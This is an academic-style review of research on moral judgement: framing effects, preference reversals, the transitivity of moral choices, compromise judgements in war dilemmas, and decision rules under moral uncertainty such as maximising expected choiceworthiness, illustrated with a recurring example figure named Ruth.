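Framing can change a person's moral judgement without changing which of two acts they think is worse. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, in which the ranking did change. The studies tested *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking a question should yield the same order of preference. Consumers were already known to violate this principle when valuing goods.

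Participants rated one or both of two kinds of killing. In one, a person kills someone directly, with shocking violence, and saves 100 others. In the other, a person kills someone indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, and saves five. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), a poster on an earlier version of the research, reports that among people who rated only one kind, the indirect killing received a more favourable average rating, 1.32 against 0.13 for the direct one. People who saw both on the same page rated the direct killing slightly higher, 0.59 against 0.50. These averages are so close that it would be safer to say the preference for indirect killing disappeared than that it reversed.

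The other reversals were larger and involved a task called *matching*. Suppose Ruth reads that an indirect killing saves five people, and is asked how many a direct killing would need to save to be equally right. She writes 30. Her answer implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is better than the indirect one. But if someone asks her which of the two is better, she may well pick the indirect killing. In the poster's studies, participants favoured the direct killing in 60% of pairs when they chose between the two acts and in 53% when they rated them, but their matching answers implied that they favoured it in 92% or 93%.

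Those comparisons were between different people. When 134 undergraduates did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, the figures were 53% for choosing or rating and 86% for matching. Ordinary week-to-week instability would not produce a change so strongly in one direction. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found the same pattern with 500 participants and more realistic cases. People put a treatment's effectiveness ahead of the patient's quality of life more often when matching than when choosing or rating.

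One plausible explanation is that matching requires people to give a number, so they think about numbers, while rating a single killing makes them think about the violence. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgements in the moment, to suit the task. If so, people may have no settled ranking for a better survey to uncover. However, matching may also push people towards a trade-off they reject. Someone who thinks that no number of lives could make the direct killing right cannot give a number that reflects their view, and any number below 100 counts as favouring that killing.

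### From framing to unreliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of several of these studies, uses framing effects to argue against *moral intuitionism*, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) sets out his argument in steps. Moral intuitions need independent support to be justified if they arise in circumstances where they are unreliable and we ought to know it. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable. Many circumstances produce framing effects, and we ought to know that they do. So our intuitions in those circumstances need independent support. The argument assumes that opposite verdicts on the same act cannot both be correct, but it does not require anyone to know which verdict is correct.

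Demaree-Cotton replies that nearly every source of belief, including eyesight, is subject to some error, so she asks how likely the framing of a case is to determine the verdict. In one experiment, participants read about a man who lies to the buyer of his car about a defect. When the buyer was a stranger in the first version and a friend in the last, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse. In the opposite order, 66% did. The difference is 22 percentage points, so she infers that 78% of people would have given the same answer either way. Across the studies she collected, the average was about 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of error, and these intuitions seem much more reliable than that.

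McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their answers. Suppose 60% approve under frame A and 40% under frame B. It could be that 20% of people would switch from approval to objection and the rest would give the same answer under both frames. It could also be that 60% approve only under A and the other 40% only under B, in which case everybody would switch. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives the smallest possible share of people who switch, so Demaree-Cotton's 80% is the largest possible share who don't.

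Researchers can address this problem by showing the same people both frames. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. But this design can overstate the effect of framing, because some people reverse their verdicts even when the question isn't reframed. Researchers need to subtract that background rate before attributing reversals to the frame.

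In one respect Demaree-Cotton judges intuition too harshly. A person who gives opposite answers under two frames is right under one of them, so if 20% of people switch and the two frames are equally common, framing guarantees an error rate of only 10%. The actual rate may be higher, because people who give the same answer under both frames may be wrong both times. Framing experiments can therefore show that a way of judging is unreliable, but even finding no framing effect wouldn't show that it is reliable.

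The laboratory figures may also understate the problem, because experiments usually vary one thing at a time, while outside the laboratory the wording, order and circumstances may all vary at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, only about half of verdicts (0.8³, or 51%) would be determined by none of them. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this worry and says that nobody has studied how frames combine. A frame can also change how strongly people hold a view without reversing it. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that this alone is a problem for philosophers who use intuitions as evidence.

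As McDonald and colleagues say, how much unreliability is acceptable depends on what is at stake. An error rate of 10% or 20% might be tolerable in a seminar but alarming in a hospital. The evidence gives people good reason to distrust their first reaction to a difficult dilemma, but much less reason to doubt that torturing children is wrong, because nobody has shown that rewording affects judgements like that one.

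### Could uncertainty excuse it?

Demaree-Cotton suspects that framing effects are unusually strong in these experiments because the cases are hard and people hold weak views about them. Research outside ethics has found smaller framing effects on strongly held attitudes. A simple model shows why this might be so. Suppose a change of frame shifts Ruth's leaning by half a standard deviation. If she would otherwise approve of an act half the time, her chance of approving is 40% under one frame and 60% under the other. If she would otherwise approve 99% of the time, the figures are about 98% and 99.5%. The same shift in leaning therefore changes her judgement much more often when she is in doubt.

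This account predicts that people with settled opinions are harder to sway. In the most direct test available, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign of this among philosophers who reported stable opinions. The account could still be right, because those philosophers may have been less settled than they thought, or may have held a stable opinion that the case was a close call.

Even if uncertainty does explain the effect, it doesn't justify it. Ruth may have good reason to be torn between the certain rescue and the gamble, but she has no reason to prefer the rescue when the form uses the word "saved" and the gamble when it uses "die". Her doubts are the same in both cases, and no serious moral theory treats the choice of verb as relevant. Even if the options are tied, the wording is a worse tie-breaker than a coin toss, because other people can use it to steer her choice. McDonald and colleagues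 give the example of a doctor whose patient might accept a treatment described by its survival rate and refuse the same treatment described by its mortality rate.

A better defence is that the two descriptions are not equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whether a problem came first or second. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those people gave under the opposite frame. Experts also presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other rational explanation may turn up. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) suggests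 one possibility, that the reversals may come from decision processes that are reasonable for a mind with limited powers. That would defend the process but not both of Ruth's answers.

### Treating like cases alike

People sometimes try to resolve inconsistencies in their moral judgements. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe one way of doing this, which they call *moral consistency reasoning*. A person who has opposite reactions to two cases that seem alike looks for a morally relevant difference between them. She can keep both verdicts if she finds one, but otherwise she is under pressure to give one up. She does not need a general principle to reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents this account as one of the more optimistic responses to the evidence that moral thinking is muddled.

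In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May give the example of someone who thinks it wrong to support cruelty to dogs but buys meat from factory farms. A friend points out that the two cases are similar. The buyer replies that dogs are intelligent, and the friend tells her how intelligent pigs are. If the buyer runs out of relevant differences, she may stop buying the meat. Parents use the same method when they ask a child who has taken a classmate's toy how he would like it if someone took his.

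Kumar and May think that psychologists have mistaken some reasoning about consistency for bias. A participant who condemns Push and then reads Switch may conclude that if sacrificing one person for five is wrong in the first case, it is also wrong in the second. On this view, the order effect is a sign that people care about consistency. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data partly fit this idea: 45% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating when Push came first, compared with 24% when Switch came first.

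However, the order of the cases still influences people's judgements. Someone who sees Push first may condemn both acts, but might have approved of one and condemned the other if they had seen Switch first. Both positions are defensible, but the choice between them should not depend on the order of the cases. Consistency reasoning might explain how participants reached their conclusions without making those conclusions any more reliable. More thought also does not always lead people to judge the cases more alike. Participants whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect were less likely than the others to rate the two boxcar cases equally (39% against 54%), perhaps because they found differences between them.

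People may also misidentify what they are reacting to. After the boxcar cases, participants said whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Push and Drop both involve killing as a means, so which one participants had seen should not have affected their answers. But among those without philosophy degrees, 60% of the people who had seen Push said that killing as a means was worse, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's explanation is that pushing a man with one's hands provokes a stronger reaction, and people used the principle to account for it.

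### What happens when people reconsider

*Moral consistency reasoning* predicts that people will reduce their inconsistencies if they have a second chance, especially when the inconsistencies are easy to see. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a test with 1,313 people. They used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and later judged them again. One group saw the cases separately both times. Another saw each pair together on one screen the second time. A third did too, but first reviewed their earlier answers and said whether these were consistent.

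For each of the five pairs, the researchers measured the gap between a person's two answers, from 0 to 5 points. They then added up the gaps, so the total could range from 0, for perfect consistency, to 25.

| Second round | Score before | Score after | Average reduction | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Together | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
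| Together, after a consistency prompt | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

The changes were small in absolute terms, partly because there was little inconsistency to remove. At the start, the two answers to a typical pair were about one point apart. Afterwards the gap was about 0.7 points for people who saw the cases separately and 0.6 for people who saw them together. Seeing a pair together reduced the gap by about a seventh of a point more than seeing the cases separately, and the standardised difference between the two groups' reductions was 0.27. The prompt made no statistically significant further difference. In the group that saw the cases together without a prompt, a quarter of the inconsistent pairs stayed exactly as inconsistent, and 7% became more so.

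The last column of the table slightly overstates how much participants corrected themselves. It covers only pairs that were inconsistent in the first round, and some of those would have moved closer by chance. The overall scores avoid this problem because they also include pairs that began consistent and could only become less so. Those scores fell in every group, so chance cannot be the whole explanation. Some participants might also have changed their answers to please the researchers, because showing two similar cases side by side strongly suggests that the answers should match.

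Still, people who saw the cases separately, without such a display or any instruction to be consistent, also brought their answers closer together. This suggests that people treat consistency as a standard for their own judgements. If Ruth regarded her varying answers as a sensible way to express doubt, she would have no reason to change them when she noticed that they varied. But many participants who acknowledged an inconsistency did not correct it. Some may not have cared enough to do so, and others may have been unable to decide which answer to give up.

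Ruth could become consistent without becoming right, by abandoning the better of two conflicting verdicts. But noticing the conflict gives her evidence that something other than the merits of the case has influenced her, or that the cases differ in a way she has not yet put into words. Someone who applied a bad rule without exception would get no such evidence. This is a limited point in favour of inconsistency, because people learn nothing from an inconsistency they do not notice.

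In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that participants recognised inconsistency more readily in other people's moral judgements than in their own. The two experiments used samples of 814 and 1,623 people, representative of the UK population. The researchers advise asking others to scrutinise our moral views (LSE, *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science*, 2025).

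## Do the varying answers have the pattern that uncertainty would produce?

We cannot learn from repeating one question whether error or doubt made Ruth change her answer, but we can learn more by asking her to compare several options. Her preferences are *transitive* if, whenever she prefers a to b and b to c, she also prefers a to c. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) distinguishes preferences that vary over time from preferences that contradict one another. If Ruth prefers a to b on Monday and b to a on Friday, her preferences have varied, but they may have been transitive on both days. A person who is unsure which of several coherent moral theories is right should have preferences that vary over time but are transitive at each moment.

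### Two models of a person who varies

In the simpler model, Ruth has one fixed ranking and sometimes fails to report it, perhaps because she misreads the question. If she makes this mistake less than half the time on every pair, the option she chooses more often is the one she prefers. Her choices will then satisfy *weak stochastic transitivity*:

if P(a over b) ≥ ½ and P(b over c) ≥ ½, then P(a over c) ≥ ½

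where P(a over b) is the probability that she chooses a when offered a and b.

In a *random utility model*, each choice follows a complete and transitive ranking, but the ranking varies from one occasion to the next. P(a over b) is then the total probability of all the rankings that put a above b. These probabilities can't take just any values. Consider the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of those three steps, so however often Ruth uses each ranking, the probabilities of the three steps cannot add up to more than 2. If she always has to pick one option from each pair, P(c over a) equals 1 − P(a over c), and the limit becomes the *triangle inequality*:

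P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

This must hold for every three options, however we label them. Regenwetter and colleagues explain that, with up to five options, choices satisfy all the triangle inequalities exactly when some mixture of strict rankings could produce them.

### Torn between three theories

The visitor to the chemical plant again has three options: divert the gas, seal the leak and die, or leave the gas. Suppose Ruth has a credence of one third in each of three theories.

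| Theory | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths, and prefer a victim who volunteers | Seal | Divert | Leave |
| Never give up your own life, and otherwise minimise deaths | Divert | Leave | Seal |
| Cause no deaths, least of all someone else's | Leave | Seal | Divert |

Each theory gives a transitive ranking. Suppose also that Ruth answers each question according to whichever theory seems most convincing at that moment, and that each theory seems most convincing a third of the time. Two of the three theories rank sealing above diverting, two rank diverting above leaving, and two rank leaving above sealing. Ruth will therefore choose the option named first in each pair two thirds of the time.

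She looks irrational by the standard of weak stochastic transitivity. She usually chooses sealing over diverting and diverting over leaving, so she should choose sealing over leaving at least half the time, but she does so only a third of the time. She passes the other test, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the maximum allowed. If she made each choice in the cycle 70% of the time, the sum would be 1.1, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain her choices.

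This pattern is Condorcet's paradox, in which three voters with coherent rankings produce majority preferences that form a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that one person's choices over time can behave like the votes of an electorate. Counting cycles does not help either. If a different theory may prevail in each of the three comparisons, Ruth's choices will form a cycle by chance in a third of rounds, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3.

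Choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and still violate the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 70% of the time. These choices look sensible, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, and the triangle inequality allows at most 1. If someone's rankings put a above b 90% of the time and b above c 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, so a should beat c at least that often.

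The choice of test has affected how irrational people seem. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky had eight students choose repeatedly between gambles, and concluded from violations of weak stochastic transitivity that people can have intransitive preferences. A later reanalysis found that only one of the violations was statistically significant. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequalities to 107 sets of choices made by groups of people in other studies, 12 sets violated them but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

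### Are moral choices transitive?

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, applies this approach to the moral preferences of 28 individuals. It compares three models. The first, the weak utility model, treats each person's choices as noisy reflections of one transitive ranking. The second is the same model with a tight limit on the noise. The third is the general random utility model, in which people's moral preferences are uncertain but always transitive.

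The choices of all 28 people were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model. The low-error model performed poorly because people's choices varied too much. If errors may not exceed 20%, for example, a person must choose the preferred option in every pair at least 80% of the time, so a 60–40 split on a single pair violates the model. The weak utility model allows such a split by counting the 40% as errors. Regenwetter and colleagues consider a theory unsatisfying if it has to allow error rates close to 50%, since nearly half of a person's choices would then count as errors.

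The researchers used Bayesian model selection to choose between the models that fitted. This method calculates how probable the observed choices are under each model, averaged over all the patterns the model permits. Fitting the choices therefore counts for little if a model permits almost any pattern. The comparison favoured random utility.

These results are good evidence that people's moral preferences are not chaotic, though 28 people is a small sample. They are weaker evidence that people switch between rival theories. Nobody's choices departed from the weak utility model enough to reject it, so the study did not find anyone with the clear majority cycle that Ruth shows in the example. That cycle would have been the most distinctive sign of a mixture of rankings, because a fixed ranking with errors cannot produce it. But people can be torn between theories without producing a cycle.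 If two theories disagree and Ruth favours one 60% of the time, her majority choices will follow that theory.

Some economists believe that cyclic choices often do reflect intransitive preferences. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, looked at response times in two sets of repeated choices between lotteries. People decide slowly when two options are close in value, which is also when noise matters most, so a cycle caused by noise should usually include a slow choice. Participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in 21% of the possible cycles in one dataset and 15% in the other. In 54% and 90% of those violations, respectively, all the choices were fast for that participant.

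That rough check would not settle Ruth's case, since she might answer quickly whichever theory prevailed. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also developed a stricter method, which combines response times with choice frequencies and is meant to rule out mixtures of rankings as well as noise. They still classified a substantial proportion of the violations as genuine. Typically, people accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for small gains in the chance of winning, then gave up a large chance of winning for a large prize, which returned them to their original option. Moral trade-offs might have the same structure, but testing this would require applying the method to moral choices.

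Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, had already objected that the original analysis of one of the two lottery datasets measured intransitivity with an index that was not based on a model of choice. Baumann (2022) argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases, so even a genuine cycle in Ruth's preferences might not show that she is irrational.

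### Why a varying ranking need not mean moral doubt

A random utility model describes how often a person uses each ranking, but not why the ranking changes. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate their model with an academic who always wants to meet her student at the place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, so her choices form the same two-thirds cycle as Ruth's, even though she has no doubts about what she wants.

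Ordinary noise can also produce a random utility pattern. Suppose Ruth gives each option a fixed moral score, but each time she judges, her impression of each score is a little too high or too low. She always picks the option that seems to score higher. Each set of impressions ranks the options by score, so the ranking is transitive and her choices will satisfy the triangle inequality. This holds even if she is certain of her moral theory and merely bad at applying it. Someone who judges by drawing a few considerations at random would produce much the same pattern.

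The pattern also appears in choices that don't involve morality. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports a study of people with damage to a region low in the front of the brain. They chose between pairs of artworks, brands and gambles, with ten pairs in each category and each pair shown 15 times. Their choices were unstable, but everyone's were consistent with a probabilistic model of transitivity. Uncertainty about ethics is an implausible explanation for unstable choices between brands.

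Doubts about the facts could also explain why answers to moral dilemmas vary. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* reports that most participants do not treat the stated outcomes as certain. They were less willing to sacrifice someone when the text said that an outcome "will" happen than when it gave the probability as 100%. If Ruth's confidence that the gas will stay in the smaller room varies from day to day, her ranking will change even though her moral views have not.

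Finally, very different mixtures of rankings can produce identical choices. Suppose Ruth chooses each option half the time in every pair. She might be evenly split between one theory and its exact opposite, use all six possible rankings of the three options equally often, or be tossing a coin. Repeating the same pairs would not distinguish these possibilities, however many times it was done, so researchers need to measure something besides her choices.

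### Compromises between soldiers and civilians

Someone torn between two considerations could give each some weight every time and settle on a compromise, rather than alternate between them. Standard sacrificial dilemmas don't allow compromises because they offer only two options, one for each side. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) presents a dilemma that allows intermediate answers.

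In one scenario, country A is certain to win a war against country B, whose rulers started it. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die but almost no civilians. If it bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose something in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants said which option they felt was morally right. Across the 21 scenarios, between 2 million and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian sacrificed saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers.

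The researchers analysed answers from 1,745 American adults, who each went through the 21 scenarios twice. In one round, neither side's victims were willing participants in the war. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Seventy-one per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once, and they did so in 58% of the cases where one was available. Participants who made any compromises in a round usually made several, so accidental responses are an unlikely explanation.

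Guzmán and colleagues tested the answers for consistency using the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), which economists apply to shoppers whose budgets and prices change. A set of choices violates GARP if one choice, or a chain of them, shows that a person ranks x at least as high as y, while another choice shows that she ranks y above x.

Two scenarios are enough to violate it. Suppose that in the first, 2 million civilians and 7 million soldiers are at risk, and Ruth spares all the civilians when she could have saved all the soldiers instead. Assuming saving more lives of either kind is better, she must think sparing 2 million civilians is better than saving 6 million soldiers. In the second, 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers are at risk, and she saves all the soldiers when she could have spared 2 million civilians and saved 3 million soldiers. So she must now think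 saving 6 million soldiers is better than sparing 2 million civilians, which contradicts her first judgement.

With 21 scenarios, a participant could commit up to 152 violations. The table gives results for the round in which neither group was willing, and for simulated participants.

| Who judged | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who made compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
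| Simulated: consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer drawn from a random participant | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | About 0% | 1% | 61 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of all participants had no violations, as did 64% and 58% of those who compromised. People also changed their answers for understandable reasons, on average sacrificing the most civilians when the civilians had supported the war and the fewest when the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has a *moral trade-off system*, which rates how right each possible outcome is and picks the highest-rated one available.

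Within a session of about 15 minutes, most participants judged much as a person with a single ranking would. This is a problem for the idea that people draw a moral theory at random each time they judge. If Ruth did that, sparing every civilian when she drew one theory and saving every soldier when she drew the other, she would repeatedly contradict herself.

The study does not show that their rankings were stable for longer than that. Every scenario appeared only once in each round, so nobody answered the same question twice. Ruth could apply one set of weights throughout a session and another set a week later, and pass the test both times. The test may also miss small variations, since moving to a neighbouring compromise often contradicts none of a person's other answers. To reconcile these results with the week-to-week reversals in other dilemmas, researchers could give the same people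 the war dilemma again after a week and check whether their answers are consistent within each session but differ between the two.

People can also pass the test by following an inflexible rule, although Guzmán and colleagues argue that no such rule could produce compromises that satisfy GARP. Suppose Ruth always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers. Apart from rounding and scenarios with no middle option, her choices satisfy GARP, because the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved is always greatest at the halfway point. She would behave as if she were maximising that product, without weighing the lives against each other. The average participant was doing more than this, since people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But some of the individuals with perfect scores may have just been following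 a rule like Ruth's.

### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues present their results as evidence against psychologist Joshua Greene's *dual-process theory*. The theory holds that people have an automatic emotional reaction against harming an innocent person, while slower reasoning leads them to favour saving the most lives. Greene had earlier compared the emotion to an alarm bell, and he and Fiery Cushman had suggested that people cannot weigh it against other considerations. If so, nobody would judge it right to kill some of the civilians and spare the rest.

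Greene (2023), in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment*, objected that the theory allows for compromise judgements, citing a version in which the brain integrates emotional aversion with a calculation of the benefits. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that he had missed their main point. They had asked how people make compromises that are consistent with one another across 21 scenarios, and the existence of compromises does not explain that consistency. They argued that the version he cited does not specify how many civilians should die and contains no process that would find the best option.

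The reply is right that Greene's theory did not predict these results, but its claim that no version of the theory could explain them is too strong. If a person's emotional aversion and calculation of benefits each added a stable amount to each option's score, and she chose the option with the highest score, her choices would also satisfy GARP. That would be a dual-process theory with a trade-off system added, and the two camps would disagree mainly about where the scores come from.

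Neither side's model shows whether a compromise expresses doubt. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, points out that a person might choose a compromise because she is convinced it is right, or because she does not know which extreme is right. The weights in the trade-off model do not distinguish how important Ruth thinks civilian lives are from how sure she is. A person who is certain that civilians matter somewhat more than soldiers might give the same answers as one who is unsure whether civilians matter equally or far more.

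### Can people tell doubts about values from doubts about facts?

If people could not distinguish normative uncertainty from uncertainty about the facts, it would be hard to measure normative uncertainty and harder to attribute any effect to it. For his thesis, Theisen worked with the psychologist Markus Germar on the Moral Uncertainty Scale, a questionnaire that measures the two separately. They asked people to describe a situation from their own lives in which they were unsure what would have been right, then to rate statements about the source of their doubt. Each participant judged a different case, so the results did not depend on the details of one story.

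Theisen and Germar analysed ratings from 265 people to see which statements received similar answers, and found three reliable groups. Two concerned empirical uncertainty, one about missing information and the other about unclear consequences. The third concerned normative uncertainty and included statements such as "Conflicting arguments come to my mind when judging this action".

In a second study, 402 people each judged eight scenarios about an oil ship in distress or a company facing public criticism. The researchers independently varied whether the effects of the options were clear and whether the options served different ends. For example, the company might choose between two climate policies, or between a climate policy and a workplace safety policy, and in some versions it was unclear how well one of the policies would work. Unclear effects mostly raised the scores for empirical uncertainty,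 and conflicting ends mostly raised the scores for normative uncertainty.

So people seem to experience the two kinds of doubt differently, even if they have never studied moral theory. But the two scores correlated at 0.78, partly because both reflected how unsure people felt overall. When Theisen and Germar controlled for this, the conflict between values had almost no effect on the empirical scores, though uncertain facts still had some effect on the normative ones. If a study measured only normative uncertainty, researchers could easily attribute to it changes that doubts about the facts had caused.

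### An experiment that would connect doubt to instability

None of these studies measured both people's credences in moral theories and how often the same people changed their answers. Theisen and Germar describe a partial precedent from political science, in which R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm studied variability in people's responses about abortion and racial policy. Alvarez and Brehm took variability to reflect a lack of information if it fell as people learned more, and ambivalence if it rose with conflict between values. Later researchers found that the statistical method did not reliably recover the right answers from simulated data.

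A better experiment would first ask participants how confident they are in each of several simple principles, such as the three in Ruth's example. Participants would then compare the options in pairs, many times over several weeks, with unrelated questions in between so that they couldn't just repeat remembered answers. If they are probability matching among the principles, how often they choose an option over another should match their total credence in the principles that rank it higher. Suppose Ruth's credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in the order of the table. The first and third principles rank sealing above diverting, so she should choose sealing 70% of the time. She should choose diverting over leaving 80% of the time, and leaving over sealing half the time. If she instead always follows the principle she thinks most likely, she should choose sealing over both alternatives and diverting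 over leaving every time, with only occasional slips.

Five options would make a much stricter test than three. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality. With five, there are 1,024 possible patterns of majority choices, and only 120 of them satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues note that the random utility model is even more restrictive. Participants should also be able to call two options equally good, which the kidney study did not allow.

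People waver more over close cases whatever the reason, so a correlation between divided credences and changing answers would not show that normative uncertainty causes the changes. Researchers would need to alter the uncertainty itself, for example by randomly assigning some participants to read arguments for one of the principles, others to read assurances that the stated outcomes are certain, and the rest to read something irrelevant. If normative uncertainty causes the instability, the arguments should make answers steadier to the extent that they make credences less evenly divided, and the assurances should have much less effect. Repeated non-moral judgements of similar difficulty, such as which of two crowds is larger, would show how error-prone each person is in general.

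The hardest part may be measuring the credences. When Theisen asked people what it means to be unsure about a moral question, in more than two thirds of cases they took the uncertainty to be about their own or their culture's values, not about a moral truth independent of both. Many participants might therefore not know how to answer a question about the probability that a theory is true. Asking them to divide 100 points among the principles would be easier, but the points might express how important each principle seems rather than how confident they are in it. The researchers would have to ask about importance and confidence separately, and more than once, because the stated credences may be as unstable as the verdicts.

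## What do theories of moral uncertainty tell a person to do?

Even if Ruth knew her credences exactly, she would need a rule for turning them into a verdict. Catholic theologians argued about such rules in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the Jansenists, who thought people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, with the more permissive Jesuits. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, mentions an early permissive rule, Bartolomé de Medina's *probabilism*, which holds that an act is not sinful if there is a reasonable probability that it is permitted. If Ruth is almost evenly divided about the switch at the chemical plant, probabilism, unlike most modern rules, allows her to push it one week and leave it the next without changing her mind about anything.

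To compare them, we can put numbers on Ruth's two theories. An option's *choiceworthiness* is how strongly a theory favours it. On theory U, the visitor must minimise deaths, and pushing the switch has a choiceworthiness of +10. On theory D, she must not turn a threat onto a bystander, and pushing the switch has a choiceworthiness of −15. Not pushing it scores 0 on both. Ruth's credence in U, *p*, is 0.58 in the first week and 0.62 in the second, and the rest of her credence is in D.

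### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest rule, *My Favourite Theory*, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Under this rule, Ruth should push the switch in both weeks and change her answer only if p drops below 0.5.

The rule needs an extra condition for ties. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone split equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view, who tries to sabotage abortion clinics on Wednesday and punishes himself for it on Thursday. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule, excluded such behaviour by adding that a person with tied theories may not follow one that he has violated more recently than the others, so even someone who is equally split has to stick to one theory.

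A deeper problem is that the recommendation depends on how we count theories. Suppose Ruth learns in the second week that U has two versions, which differ only in rare cases, and she finds them equally plausible. Each now has a credence of 0.31, which makes D her favourite at 0.38, so under the rule she should leave the switch alone. Yet she is as confident as before that pushing it is right. Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that almost everyone's favourite theory will then have a tiny credence. Someone might have 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 theories that differ slightly from one another but all oppose utilitarianism in the case at hand. Under the rule, she should still follow utilitarianism. Gustafsson has since abandoned the rule because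 it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation, on every theory the person takes seriously, than another series open to her.

Under *My Favourite Option*, a person chooses whichever option is most likely to be right, which avoids the counting problem. Splitting U in two therefore makes no difference to Ruth, and she pushes the switch in both weeks.

### Weighing the stakes

Neither rule takes account of how wrong an act might be. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who can give a drug to a person, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Giving either patient the whole drug has a 50% chance of being extremely wrong, while splitting it is slightly wrong on both views. Splitting seems sensible, but a rule that only allows options that are best on some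 theory would exclude it.

The main alternative is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. For each option, Ruth multiplies its score on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. For pushing the switch, the total is

10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15

which is above 0, the score for leaving it, when p is greater than 0.6. At 0.58 the total is −0.5, so she should leave the switch. At 0.62 it is +0.5, so she should push it. Ruth has reversed her verdict by applying one fixed rule correctly both times, with no randomness and no mistake.

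This is the best defence of Ruth's inconsistency so far, but it covers only changes in credence that cross the threshold. If her credence had moved from 0.65 to 0.95, a much bigger change of mind, her verdict should have stayed the same. The defence also depends on applying the rule to her actual credences, even if they drifted without new evidence. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the rule should be applied that way. Sepielli thinks a person's own confidence is the wrong basis, because it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi for being very confident in Nazi morality.

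Ruth also probably could not tell a credence of 0.58 from one of 0.62. If she can say only that her credence lies between 0.55 and 0.65, the expected score of pushing the switch lies between −1.25 and +1.25, and the rule does not determine whether she should push it. But a mistake this close to the threshold matters little. If she pushes the switch when p is 0.58, she loses only half a point of expected choiceworthiness, in a choice where the theories put 10 and 15 points at stake.

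### Looking for a compromise

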